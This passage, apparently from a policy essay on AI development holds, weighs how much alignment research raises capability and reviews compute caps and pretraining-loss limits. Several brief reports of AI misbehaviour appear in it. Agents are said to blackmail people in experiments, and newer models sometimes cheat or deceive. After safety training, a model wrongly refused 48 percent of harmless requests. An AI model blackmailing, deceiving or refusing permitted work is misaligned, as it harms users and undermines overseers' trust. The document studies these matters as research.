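About ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal erased more than the model had gained from learning to reason, lowering its score on competition mathematics from 91.6 to 48.8. SafeChain reduced performance by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. Results varied by model. On graduate science questions, SafeChain lowered the score of a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek model by just 1 point, possibly because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples.

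The first two rows also show that capability training can weaken safety, since reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that leading reasoning models are often at least as vulnerable as earlier ones.

The experiment is a harsh test because Huang's team trained only on refusals, whereas a lab would normally mix in other material. A model trained for five passes only on very short reasoning may simply learn to stop reasoning early. That would lower its elicited performance, but some further training might reverse the loss.

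### Reducing the loss

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that safety training harmed reasoning because the training text was unlike the model's own. They had the target model reword the safety examples, kept the original wording wherever a rewrite was rambling or commented on the task, and trained on the result. For the smaller s1.1-7B, ordinary training on DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5. Training on the rewritten examples lowered it only to 48.7, though 96.3 percent of answers were safe, compared with 99.5 percent after ordinary training. On two other datasets, using the rewritten examples instead of the originals raised the score after training from 40.7 to 44.1 and from 21.1 to 42.3.

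The same team found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, and that its reasoning got worse as they added more of the original data. The model could apparently already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of the loss in reasoning in these experiments may therefore come from training on a hundred times more data than necessary.

Gradient projection changes the training step instead of the data. At each step, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* also computes gradients for small samples of general tasks, and removes from the safety gradient whatever lies along them:

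g̃ = g − Σ (g · uⱼ)uⱼ

Here g is the safety gradient and the uⱼ are the general-task directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. If g is (3, 4) and the only general-task direction is (1, 0), the model moves along (0, 4). It still learns to refuse, and for small steps its performance on the sampled tasks should barely change.

The method worked well for following instructions and less consistently for knowledge. These are the scores of two small models after two stages of safety training:

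| Model and test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusing harmful requests | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, following instructions | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, general knowledge | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusing harmful requests | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |

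Safety training barely affected the models' knowledge, even without projection. It most reduced their ability to follow instructions, which is odd for an alignment technique.

*SAVeR²* combines projection with reinforcement learning. An AI grader scores separate parts of each response, such as whether the reasoning identifies a harmful request and whether the final answer agrees with the reasoning. The model also practises mathematics, programming and other questions with checkable answers, and the method removes the part of the safety gradient that would make it worse at these. On a set of safety tests, a 7-billion-weight model improved from 44.0 to 92.8 and a 14-billion-weight model from 65.8 to 94.3. Average scores on mathematics, code and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for the smaller model and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for the larger one. The full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3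 points on a test of general knowledge, the only general test reported for it.

The capability loss from alignment training had almost disappeared, but partly because the team was also training the model in mathematics and code. A little more of that training would have produced a gain. During a hold, an inspector would have to decide whether such training was preserving old skills or teaching new ones, even though it would look the same in both cases.

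General tests also don't measure wrong refusals, one of the drawbacks users notice most. After this safety training, the model refused 48 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with less than 5 percent for the model without safety training. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced wrong refusals to 22 percent.

All these methods start from a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead did the alignment work during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one of them, about 1 percent of the text was invented articles, stories and papers in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. When asked what an AI assistant would do in various dilemmas, this model chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary model. On questions that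 none of the invented documents covered, the rates were 6 and 40 percent. Much of the difference remained after post-training.

The average score on seven capability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45 when Tice's team added the documents throughout pretraining, and to 0.47 when it added them only near the end. The team calls this effect marginal. That is reasonable for the average, but scores on two of the tests, on elementary science and physical common sense, each fell by 11 points when the documents were added throughout. The team ran each version only once, so some of this may be chance. A hold would rule out repeating the full experiment on a frontier model. The late version needs far less training, and whoever writes a rule against pretraining would have to decide whether the rule covers it.

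### Research that trains no stronger model

Evaluations, interpretability and theory leave the model unchanged. They can raise capability only if someone uses the results to build or train another model.

A good evaluation gives other researchers something to aim at, and two tests from oversight research have become standard targets for people trying to improve reasoning. GPQA's science questions were meant to be hard enough for realistic experiments in scalable oversight, and MATH-500 is the set of 500 competition problems on which Lightman's team tested its step-by-step reward model. Huang, Xie and both projection teams use GPQA or MATH-500 to measure capability. Some evaluations are much less useful for improving capability. A lab that learns a certain jailbreak works on its model can fix that weakness, but the fix won't make the model better at physics.

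Interpretability has a better-known case of spillover. In 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it then. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared once, an induction head helps the model write "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". The work was part of an effort to understand what happens inside transformers, the design nearly all large language models use.

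In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for an alternative to the transformer that needed less compute, because the transformer's central operation, attention, takes a great deal of it on long texts. They tested earlier alternatives on small artificial tasks, one of them modelled on induction heads, and found that those designs were bad at recalling earlier words and comparing them. They then built H3, which could do both and came close to a transformer of similar size at predicting ordinary text. In *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), Poli, Massaroli and colleagues used similar tasks to develop a successor that matched transformers of modest size with about 20 percent less training compute.

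Interpretability gave these teams a useful test, and they did the engineering themselves. Recall is an old problem in neural network design, so they might have found the weakness without induction heads. Interpretability's contribution is hard to measure, and neither design replaced the transformer at the frontier. But the case shows that describing how a model works can help people build a more efficient one. A lab under a hold could not train a frontier model with a new design, but it could keep the design until the hold ended.

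Researchers can also use interpretability to train the models they study. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), a team at the interpretability company Goodfire ran detectors on a model's internal activity to find signs that it was making up a fact. They used those signs as the reward in reinforcement learning, which taught Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct doubtful claims. With the detectors also running during use, the model was 58 percent less likely to invent facts, and its scores on standard tests held steady. A hold on latent ability would probably allow this training, but a hold on usefulness would not. Interpretability used this way is another source of feedback, so it can raise performance for the same reasons as a better judge.

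Theoretical alignment work usually contributes least to capability. A proof about when an AI would accept being switched off doesn't tell an engineer how to train a better model. Theory about training is more likely to raise capability. For example, gradient projection came from research on continual learning, which tries to teach a network new tasks without making it forget old ones. A lab that perfects it to remove the safety tax, the capability a model loses in safety training, can use the same equation to teach a model chemistry without making its French worse.

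The last table lists these results with the earlier ones on feedback and judges. The figures come from different models and tests, so they show only the rough size of each effect.

| Kind of work | Usual effect on the trained model | Size where measured | Value as know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness | More useful, with mixed test scores | People preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time | High |
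| Better judges and verifiers | Up | A small model's medical score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge | High |
| Refusal training alone, for reasoning models | Down | 7 to 39 points on average reasoning scores | Low |
| Refusal training in the model's own words | Down, but less | 9 to 16 points | Some |
| Safety training with practice in mathematics and code | Roughly level | From a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.5 | Some |
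| Documents about well-behaved AI in pretraining | Slightly down | 2 to 4 points | Low |
| Evaluations | None directly | Nobody has measured the indirect effect | Some, when a test becomes a target |
| Interpretability for understanding | None directly | Influenced H3 and Hyena, by an unknown amount | Usually low, occasionally high |
| Interpretability as a reward | More reliable | 58% fewer invented facts, with test scores steady | Potentially high |
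| Theory of agents and goals | None | None measured | Low |

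## The argument that alignment research must raise capability

Better feedback and better judges have made models more capable, while refusal training has made some models less capable. Some people argue that these differences hardly matter, because alignment and capability are so closely tied that any hold that permits alignment research will also let capability advance.

### Belrose and Altman

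In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that an AI pause would backfire, partly because it would damage alignment research. She reasoned that nobody gets a complicated system right the first time, so researchers have to build something, see how it misbehaves and correct it. A pause would interrupt this process by limiting them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

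Belrose believed that alignment had made great progress, and gave RLHF, Constitutional AI and criticism written by models as examples. She expected some readers to object that these advances also raised capability, and so were not really alignment. She thought this objection proved her point that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable", and that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capability research is on hold.

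She also points out that until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. By her account, they spent those years on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, and achieved very little. She calls this period the last "pause" and expects another one to achieve just as little.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made a shorter version of the argument earlier that year in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capability separately, because they are correlated in many ways and OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. But he also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, which is possible only if the two can grow at different rates. He suggested that the most advanced projects might one day have to agree to limit how fast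 they increase the compute used for new models, so he evidently didn't think the correlation ruled out slowing down.

### The argument in four premises

Neither of them claimed that alignment research always raises capability. Belrose wrote "almost", and Altman wrote that the two "often" have to advance together. To show that every hold with alignment research in it must leak, someone would need premises like these:

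1. Alignment research makes models better at doing what people want.
2. A model that is better at doing what people want is more capable.
3. Researchers can do this work only by training frontier models.
4. Nobody can keep the results out of frontier models.

It would follow that alignment research during a hold must raise frontier capability.

The argument could hold even if researchers don't have to train frontier models. If the results always reach frontier models, research on small models also raises frontier capability, though less directly. But the argument is much weaker if a lab can keep the results out of its frontier models, because the lab could then experiment on a copy of its best model and delete the copy afterwards.

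This argument is also easy to confuse with its converse, that alignment research needs capable models to study. Belrose and Altman mostly argue the converse, but alignment research undermines a hold only if it produces more capable models. A biologist may need a powerful microscope, but using one doesn't make microscopes more powerful. If alignment research needs new capability without producing it, a hold would stop capability from rising but deprive the research of the models it needs. If it produces capability without needing more, the research would go well during a hold, but capability would still rise.

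### Doing what people want

Plenty of alignment research does not make a model better at doing what people want. Refusal training makes it do less of what some users want, and most theory and interpretability research leaves the model unchanged. Defining "alignment" as getting a model to do what its user asks would make the premise true by definition, but it would leave out much of the work a hold is supposed to make time for, such as finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers.

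Belrose uses a narrower definition of alignment elsewhere in the essay. To show that GPT-4 can count as aligned even though users can trick it into saying harmful things, she relies on Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned as long as it is trying to do what a person wants. That makes alignment and capability separate properties, though one training run may improve both. Whether improving one also improves the other in practice depends on the technique, and nearly all her examples are techniques that improve both.

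A model that does more of what people want is certainly more useful, but its latent ability may not have changed. Whether this counts as a capability gain depends on what the hold limits. Christiano wrote in 2023 that RLHF did not appear to increase the capabilities that bear directly on risk, and mattered mainly because it made AI more useful. That view was reasonable for the chatbots of the time but is less reassuring for agents, because feedback that teaches an agent to finish long tasks could also help it finish a long cyberattack.

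Carlsmith warns against treating capability as a single scale that ends in superintelligence. AI with narrow skills, little independence or short-sighted goals might provide many of the same benefits with less danger. He suspects, though, that the tradeoffs will be harsher than supporters of this approach hope. If he is right that such systems are possible, a capability hold need not prevent every improvement in how well AI does what people want.

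### Whether the research needs frontier models

"Frontier" can mean the strongest models that exist or models stronger than any that exist. A hold forbids developers to build stronger models but lets researchers study existing ones. So the claim that alignment research needs the frontier is an argument against a hold only if researchers would soon run out of things to learn from existing models.

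Belrose worried that researchers would be stuck with GPT-4. A hold that began now would leave them with much stronger models, which can work as agents and sometimes cheat or deceive. Amodei agrees with Belrose about 2023 but thinks these newer models give researchers plenty to study. Belrose's argument about research is much weaker against a hold that begins now.

Her history also omits that RLHF, which she cites as one of alignment's successes, dates from the period she calls a pause, as does debate. Researchers invented some of the field's most important methods when they had only weak models to try them on.

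But they could not always tell whether the methods worked, and on this point the history supports Belrose. Christiano expected debate, and related methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later said he had been wrong by about a factor of a hundred. A team that invents an oversight method during a hold may also be unable to tell whether the method has failed or the models are still too weak for it.

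The forum post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) prompted a similar exchange. One reply conceded that alignment research might need more advanced AI to progress, but pointed out that it might not, since very little effort has gone into theory. If theory made no progress, governments could lift the pause and let capability grow slowly. This is sensible, but somebody would have to work out whether research had stalled because it lacked stronger models or because the problem is hard. Labs eager to resume training would be quick to blame the lack of stronger models.

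Another participant argued that there is still plenty to learn from existing models. Someone had compared using today's models to align future AI to trying to make jetliners safe while people still fly turboprops. The participant replied that nobody has yet made the turboprops safe or worked out a proper theory of why they stay in the air.

### A count of 477 safety papers

In 2026 an analyst writing on LessWrong tried to measure how often safety research has needed frontier models. The analyst took 521 papers and blog posts, published between 2019 and 2025, from three annual reviews of technical AI safety. The analyst then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge how far each one's main result depended on frontier capability, based on the text, the date, the models in the experiments and information about the strongest model available at the time. There was too little evidence to judge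 44 of the papers and posts, which left 477.

GPT-5.6 Sol put each paper in one of four categories:

- **No model needed.** One example is a set of definitions and proofs about reward hacking.
- **Weaker models were enough.** A defence against unforeseen failures belongs here, because the researchers had shown that it worked on Llama 2 7B and some older, specialised models.
- **Stronger models helped.** An experiment on blackmail by AI agents included some of the best models of 2025, but DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model, also resorted to blackmail in 79 percent of trials.
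- **A frontier model was necessary.** OpenAI's work on "deliberative alignment", which has a model reason about written safety rules before it answers, established its main result only with o1, one of the most capable models of its day.

A paper that used a frontier model counted as needing one only if there was evidence that a weaker model would not have been enough. Only 13 papers, or 2.7 percent, qualified. Another 59 needed no model, 248 needed only weaker models, and 157 benefited from stronger ones.

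| Papers | No model, or weaker models enough | Stronger models helped | Frontier model necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| The 96 most cited per year | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| With a frontier lab involved | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Without a frontier lab | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

The most cited papers depended more on strong models, which fits Altman's remark about OpenAI's best safety work. But people may cite frontier labs' papers partly because the labs are well known. The labs contributed to 36 percent of the papers whose origin the analyst could identify, and to 52 percent of the highly cited ones.

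The subfields differed even more. Stronger models helped with 62.5 percent of the work on evaluations, as one would expect, since its purpose is to find out what new models do. Control and monitoring had the highest share of papers that needed a frontier model, at 8.9 percent. Researchers in that subfield try to contain a model that may be working against them, and a weak model offers little resistance. Weaker models were enough for 86.5 percent of the 104 interpretability papers and all 43 theory papers. A hold would therefore interfere much less with interpretability than with testing control methods.

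The share of papers that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5 percent in 2023 to 1.9 percent in 2025. A larger change came earlier, when the share that needed no more than weaker models fell from 88 percent in 2019–2022 to 61 percent in 2023. The analyst suggests that the arrival of good chat models may explain this drop, since they gave researchers something new to experiment on. Capability growth did help alignment research in that period, as Belrose argued. Llama 2 7B exists only because of earlier capability research, so the count cannot show how the field would have fared if progress had stopped in 2019.

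Even the 13 papers that needed a frontier model needed only one that existed at the time. During a hold, labs would keep their existing frontier models and could do more work of that kind. They would lose the chance to study behaviour that appears only in stronger models, and a count of past papers can't show how important that behaviour will be.

The labels are also uncertain. The analyst checked ten papers by hand and agreed exactly with GPT-5.6 Sol on five. The other five were off by one category. None of the disagreements involved papers that needed a frontier model, but this is weak evidence because a random sample of ten would contain only about 0.3 such papers on average. A better check used 100 papers and instructions that favoured finding dependence. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged a frontier model necessary for 5 percent, compared with none under the ordinary instructions. The low share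 of papers that needed a frontier model therefore seems fairly robust, while the share that stronger models merely helped is less certain.

The largest gap is unpublished work inside the frontier labs, where research that depends on the newest models is most likely to be. The published work is also biased toward questions that can be answered without training a frontier model or looking inside one, because most academics can do neither. If some important questions do require that access, few outsiders will have written papers about them.

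The count measures whether safety research needs capable models, but a hold is weakened by research that produces capability. The original RLHF experiments used small networks playing video games, so they would probably have counted as needing only weaker models, yet the method later helped turn GPT-3 into a product. A test of whether the newest model will blackmail people may need that model, but running the test doesn't require training anything. A hold that allowed only research on small models could therefore permit another method that raises capability as RLHF did, while blocking a harmless evaluation.

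### Keeping results out of frontier models

Alignment researchers generally want their results to reach frontier models. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", which depends partly on other companies adopting its safety techniques once it publishes them. Labs have a similar incentive internally, because a technique for making powerful models safe is of little use if it is never applied to one. If a new training method makes a model both less deceptive and better at long tasks, the lab will probably want to use it and will get both effects. This is the best reason to think capability gains from alignment research will reach the frontier.

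But the argument works only if labs cannot keep the results out of their products during the hold. A lab could test its methods on research copies that no customer uses, and wait until the hold ends to improve its products. It could also publish evidence of a fault without the training recipe that fixed it. The first choice would leave customers using a model with known faults, and the second would leave other labs to find their own remedies. A lab might reasonably find these drawbacks unacceptable, but that would be its decision and would not show that the research had to raise frontier capability.

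Ideas are harder to contain than trained models. Carlsmith observes that research on algorithms is much harder to restrict than access to compute, because it is harder to monitor or prevent. Better algorithms also get more capability out of any compute that escapes the restrictions. A published reward method might therefore help a rival outside the hold more than it helps the lab that invented it, since that lab has stopped training larger models.

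It is fairly safe to assume that useful results will spread to frontier models over several years, but a careful lab could probably prevent most of that spread for six months. How far results spread depends more on how long the hold lasts and who has joined it than on anything about alignment research itself.

### Some, most or all

Some alignment research clearly raises capability. The example of RLHF is enough to establish this, without any of the four premises. But the claim that all alignment research must raise capability is false, because there are many exceptions in theory and refusal training.

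The claim that most alignment research raises capability is harder to judge, partly because "most" could refer to papers, people or compute. Theory and interpretability, which don't directly train a stronger model, account for 147 of the 477 scored papers, or 31 percent. Including evaluations would add more such work. The balance may differ when measured by compute, since a frontier lab can use far more on one round of reinforcement learning than a theorist uses in a career.

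Making the premises less absolute barely helps the argument. Suppose that 80 percent of alignment projects make models better at what people want, that 80 percent of those improvements count as capability gains under the hold's rules, and that 80 percent of those gains reach frontier models before the hold ends. Even with these invented figures, which are generous to the argument, only 51 percent of projects would raise frontier capability during the hold, because the uncertainty in each step compounds.

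Capability could still rise substantially during a hold even if most alignment projects contributed nothing to it. Research on feedback and scalable oversight is among the work that labs most want to do, and it is also among the most likely to raise capability.

### How much capability would get through

In 2023, Christiano defended his work on RLHF, arguing that he expected capability gains from safety research to be a small part of all AI progress because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and are not focused on speeding it up. He added that AI research has diminishing returns when many people work on it at once, so a few more make little difference. He allowed that the details of a particular case could change this conclusion.

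Christiano's own case suggests that the number of safety researchers may be a poor guide to how much their work raises capability. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. If one safety researcher can rank that high, most of the capability spillover may come from a few unusually useful projects.

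A hold would also weaken two of Christiano's reasons. Safety researchers would no longer be a small part of the field, because labs would move people and compute into safety work. In Gan's "pause with safety", compute for safety research grows elevenfold. And since nobody would be working on capability directly, alignment researchers could find easy discoveries that others would normally have made first. Alignment researchers would still not be aiming to raise capability, so there is still good reason to expect less spillover from them than from the same number of capability researchers.

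Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose frontier capability normally grows by 100 units a year, with 95 coming from capability research and 5 from alignment research. A complete hold stops the 95 and leaves the 5. Progress is then a twentieth as fast as before, and all of it is spillover. Now suppose AI agents allow labs to do ten times as much alignment research, and that its output grows with the square root of the work put in. The spillover becomes

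5 × √10 ≈ 16 units a year

If models gain 16 units a year during the hold instead of 5, the hold still prevents 84 percent of normal progress, but it delays them much less. They would take a little over six years to gain what they normally gain in one, instead of 20 years.

The square root is only one guess about how quickly returns diminish. The general formula is 5 × mᵃ, where m is how many times as much alignment research the labs do, and a is 1 if output keeps pace with the work and smaller if returns diminish. The result depends heavily on a:

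| Amount of alignment research | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before the hold | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 16 | 50 |
| 100 times as much | 20 | 50 | 500 |

The last figure is absurd as a forecast, since it would mean that capability grew five times as fast during a hold as without one. But it shows why someone who expects AI agents to multiply research output with little loss should worry about a hold that lets those agents do unlimited alignment research.

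Spillover will probably be smaller than these figures suggest. Alignment methods normally get some of their value from new base models, as RLHF did from GPT-3. Without new base models, even the original 5 units might shrink. Gains from training the same base model should also get harder to find. If spillover started at 16 units and halved every year, the total would stay below 32 units, about a third of a normal year's progress, however long the hold lasted. That limit would not apply to know-how, which a lab could save for its next base model.

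The 95 units might not stop, either. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. If a hold stops so little, ordinary capability research will raise capability far more than spillover from alignment work, which becomes the main problem only when the rest of the hold is working.

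In the example with 16 units, a complete hold roughly triples alignment output and cuts capability growth by 84 percent, so Altman's ratio of safety progress to capability progress rises about twentyfold. But models would still get closer to a dangerous level each year. Labs might not be able to make up for the lost time with more agents, because some experiments can't be designed until earlier ones finish.

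A lab could also reduce spillover through its choice of projects, for example by doing more interpretability and fewer rounds of training against better judges. If it picked work with a quarter of the usual spillover, the 16 units would fall to 4, less than before the hold began, even with ten times as much research. But researchers who think scalable oversight is one of the best hopes for controlling stronger AI would object that the lab was giving up the work that most needed the extra time.

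## Rules for separating alignment work from capability work

A lab can reduce spillover by choosing its projects carefully, but outsiders have little reason to trust those choices unless they can check them. The rules proposed in 2026 limit different things. A compute cap limits how much computing a lab spends on capability research, while a loss limit restricts how good its base models may become. A waiting period delays the use of the newest models in AI research, and a research ban forbids some topics. A better reward model would count against a lab under some of these rules but not others.

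### Compute caps

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for the AI Futures Project. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the figures. The company would have to keep the capability share below a cap.

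Under one strict rule, compute counts as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capability, even when the same work also improves safety. This includes compute used to run experiments to improve algorithms and data, generate and filter training data, train more capable models, and run any AI agents that help with these. If the lab trains on its customers' conversations, the compute that produced them counts too.

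The plan includes an example of a lab before and after it shifts its compute:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If the customer conversations used in training are included, the capability share falls from 66 to 20 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers. Exempt research grows less than threefold, compared with elevenfold for safety research in Gan's "pause with safety". That leaves much less room for spillover into capability, especially since the exempt research has already been separated from capability work.

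On the project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

To show how the company sorted its work, each report would describe about 30 projects from the exempt research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Suppose a tenth of the exempt compute really goes to capability work. The chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covers such a project is

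1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

If only 2 percent of the exempt compute is misclassified, the chance that some of it turns up in a single report is 45 percent, but it is nearly certain to turn up within six months of fortnightly reports. Recognising it is harder, because a lab could truthfully describe a better reward model as research on reward hacking.

Such misclassification is one of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen, partly because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Another is moving the work to computers outside the company. They don't think the basic plan is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab that reports using 15 percent for capability could be using 21 percent. They also want companies to publish the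 figures where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 and later in financial disclosures.

Some of this has started voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its compute, and measures how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

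Other rules would need similar records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a lab could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a rule about which models may help with research depends on knowing what every chip is used for.

Compute is a poor measure of how much some alignment techniques raise capability. InstructGPT took very little compute, yet it turned GPT-3 into a product. A lab allowed to spend 15 percent of its compute on capability would have plenty to develop better reward models. The cap would slow such work mainly by making it compete with other capability research and by leaving less compute for the experiments that show which ideas work.

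### What counts as a capability activity

Dean and Larsen admit that their category has no crisp definition and many borderline cases. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to make it precise enough for a law or a company's public commitment. They want a definition that would let restrictions on "capabilities activities" substantially slow AI progress, even if companies adjusted or renamed their work to escape the restrictions. They also want it to be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how useful it is for capability.

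Counting everything an AI company does as a capability activity would meet all these requirements. Westover and Sheffield consider this option but prefer a more complicated definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety and give outsiders access to their models, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping these two if auditors found the definition too hard to apply.

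A safety exemption has to be narrow, or a lab could move its whole post-training team into the safety department and continue the same work. Looking for signs of deception inside a finished model is a good candidate for the exemption, but retraining the company's main assistant on better feedback is a poor one, even if the team's motive is safety.

Westover and Sheffield would rather class harmless work as capability research than exempt capability research as harmless. Under a compute cap, the second error can do more damage. Suppose a lab may use 15 units of compute for capability research and 11 for exempt research, and it has a reward-model project that takes 2 units. If the project is harmless but auditors count it against the cap, the lab loses at most 2 units of other capability research. If the project greatly improves capability but auditors exempt it, the lab can expand it to all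 11 exempt units. The lab would then be using 26 units to improve capability, nearly three quarters more than the cap allows.

This preference has a drawback for alignment. Work on feedback and oversight would share the capped compute with projects chosen for their commercial value, and a lab might well cut the oversight work first. Under a complete hold, the cap would be zero, so counting a project as capability research would forbid it, which is a much more serious mistake than making it compete for 2 units.

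Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That is sensible for most office work, but InstructGPT shows that a small training run can matter a lot. A small research project like Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment could also matter a lot, if its method worked on production models.

### Publishing the safety research

Lifland and colleagues have suggested a way to avoid most of the sorting of research into alignment and capability work. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. At most 5 percent would remain for private capability work. A company could still use its safety compute for capability research, but it would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors.

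The safety share would start at about 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability. It would rise towards 25 percent if the research improved safety without improving capability much. Researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, but the auditors would ensure that any progress on capability was public.

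In the plan's projections, Lifland and colleagues assume that safety research using 25 percent of a lab's compute raises capability as much as another 5 percent used for capability research. This makes safety compute a fifth as productive for capability as capability compute, and the spillover doubles the lab's effective capability share from 5 to 10 percent. If safety compute were half as productive, the effective share would be 17.5 percent. Nobody has measured the true figure, and it probably depends on how much of the compute goes to reward models.

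The size of this spillover also matters in the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). In that model, a lab loses very little by committing a fixed share of compute to safety before it knows how well the research will work, unless safety work also advances capability. In the main scenario, moving more compute from customers to safety, especially early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without changing when each capability arrives. Spillover would make capabilities arrive sooner and undo some of the benefit.

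Mandatory publication weakens a company's incentive to disguise capability research, but it also spreads the findings, even to labs outside the hold. Lifland and colleagues mention that auditors could instead estimate how much a company would gain from using its safety findings in its frontier models, and adjust the required safety share accordingly. This would be slower and more subjective, but it would provide the measurement missing from their own projections.

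### Limits on pretraining loss

A limit can also apply to the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not train past a limit until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, he made the proposal on November 22, 2026, when he published OpenAI's losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model.

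Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N words,

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ)

where p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a model gives probabilities of one half and one eighth to the correct words in a two-word text. Its loss is 1.39. Researchers often convert this to "perplexity", which is e raised to the power of the loss, or 4 in this case. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.

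Loss has some advantages as a basis for a limit. Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also values loss as a research tool. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), his reply to Pachocki, he says that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

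However, a limit on pretraining loss does not restrict gains from later training with human feedback, better judges or problems with checkable answers, because that loss describes the model before reinforcement learning begins. For example, people found InstructGPT more useful than the GPT-3 model it started from, but the two have the same pretraining loss.

Kaplan first objects that these gains can be large. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his article, gives his figures for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A minimum permitted loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Lorica also compares GPT-4o with o3, whose losses were about the same, and attributes much of the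 difference in capability to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also worries that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Changing how it trains the model could be enough, and would let the company evade the limit with almost no sacrifice. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately absurd example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would notice this, but subtler changes, such as splitting text into pieces differently or training the model to predict several pieces at once, would be harder to judge because a lab might have good reasons for them.

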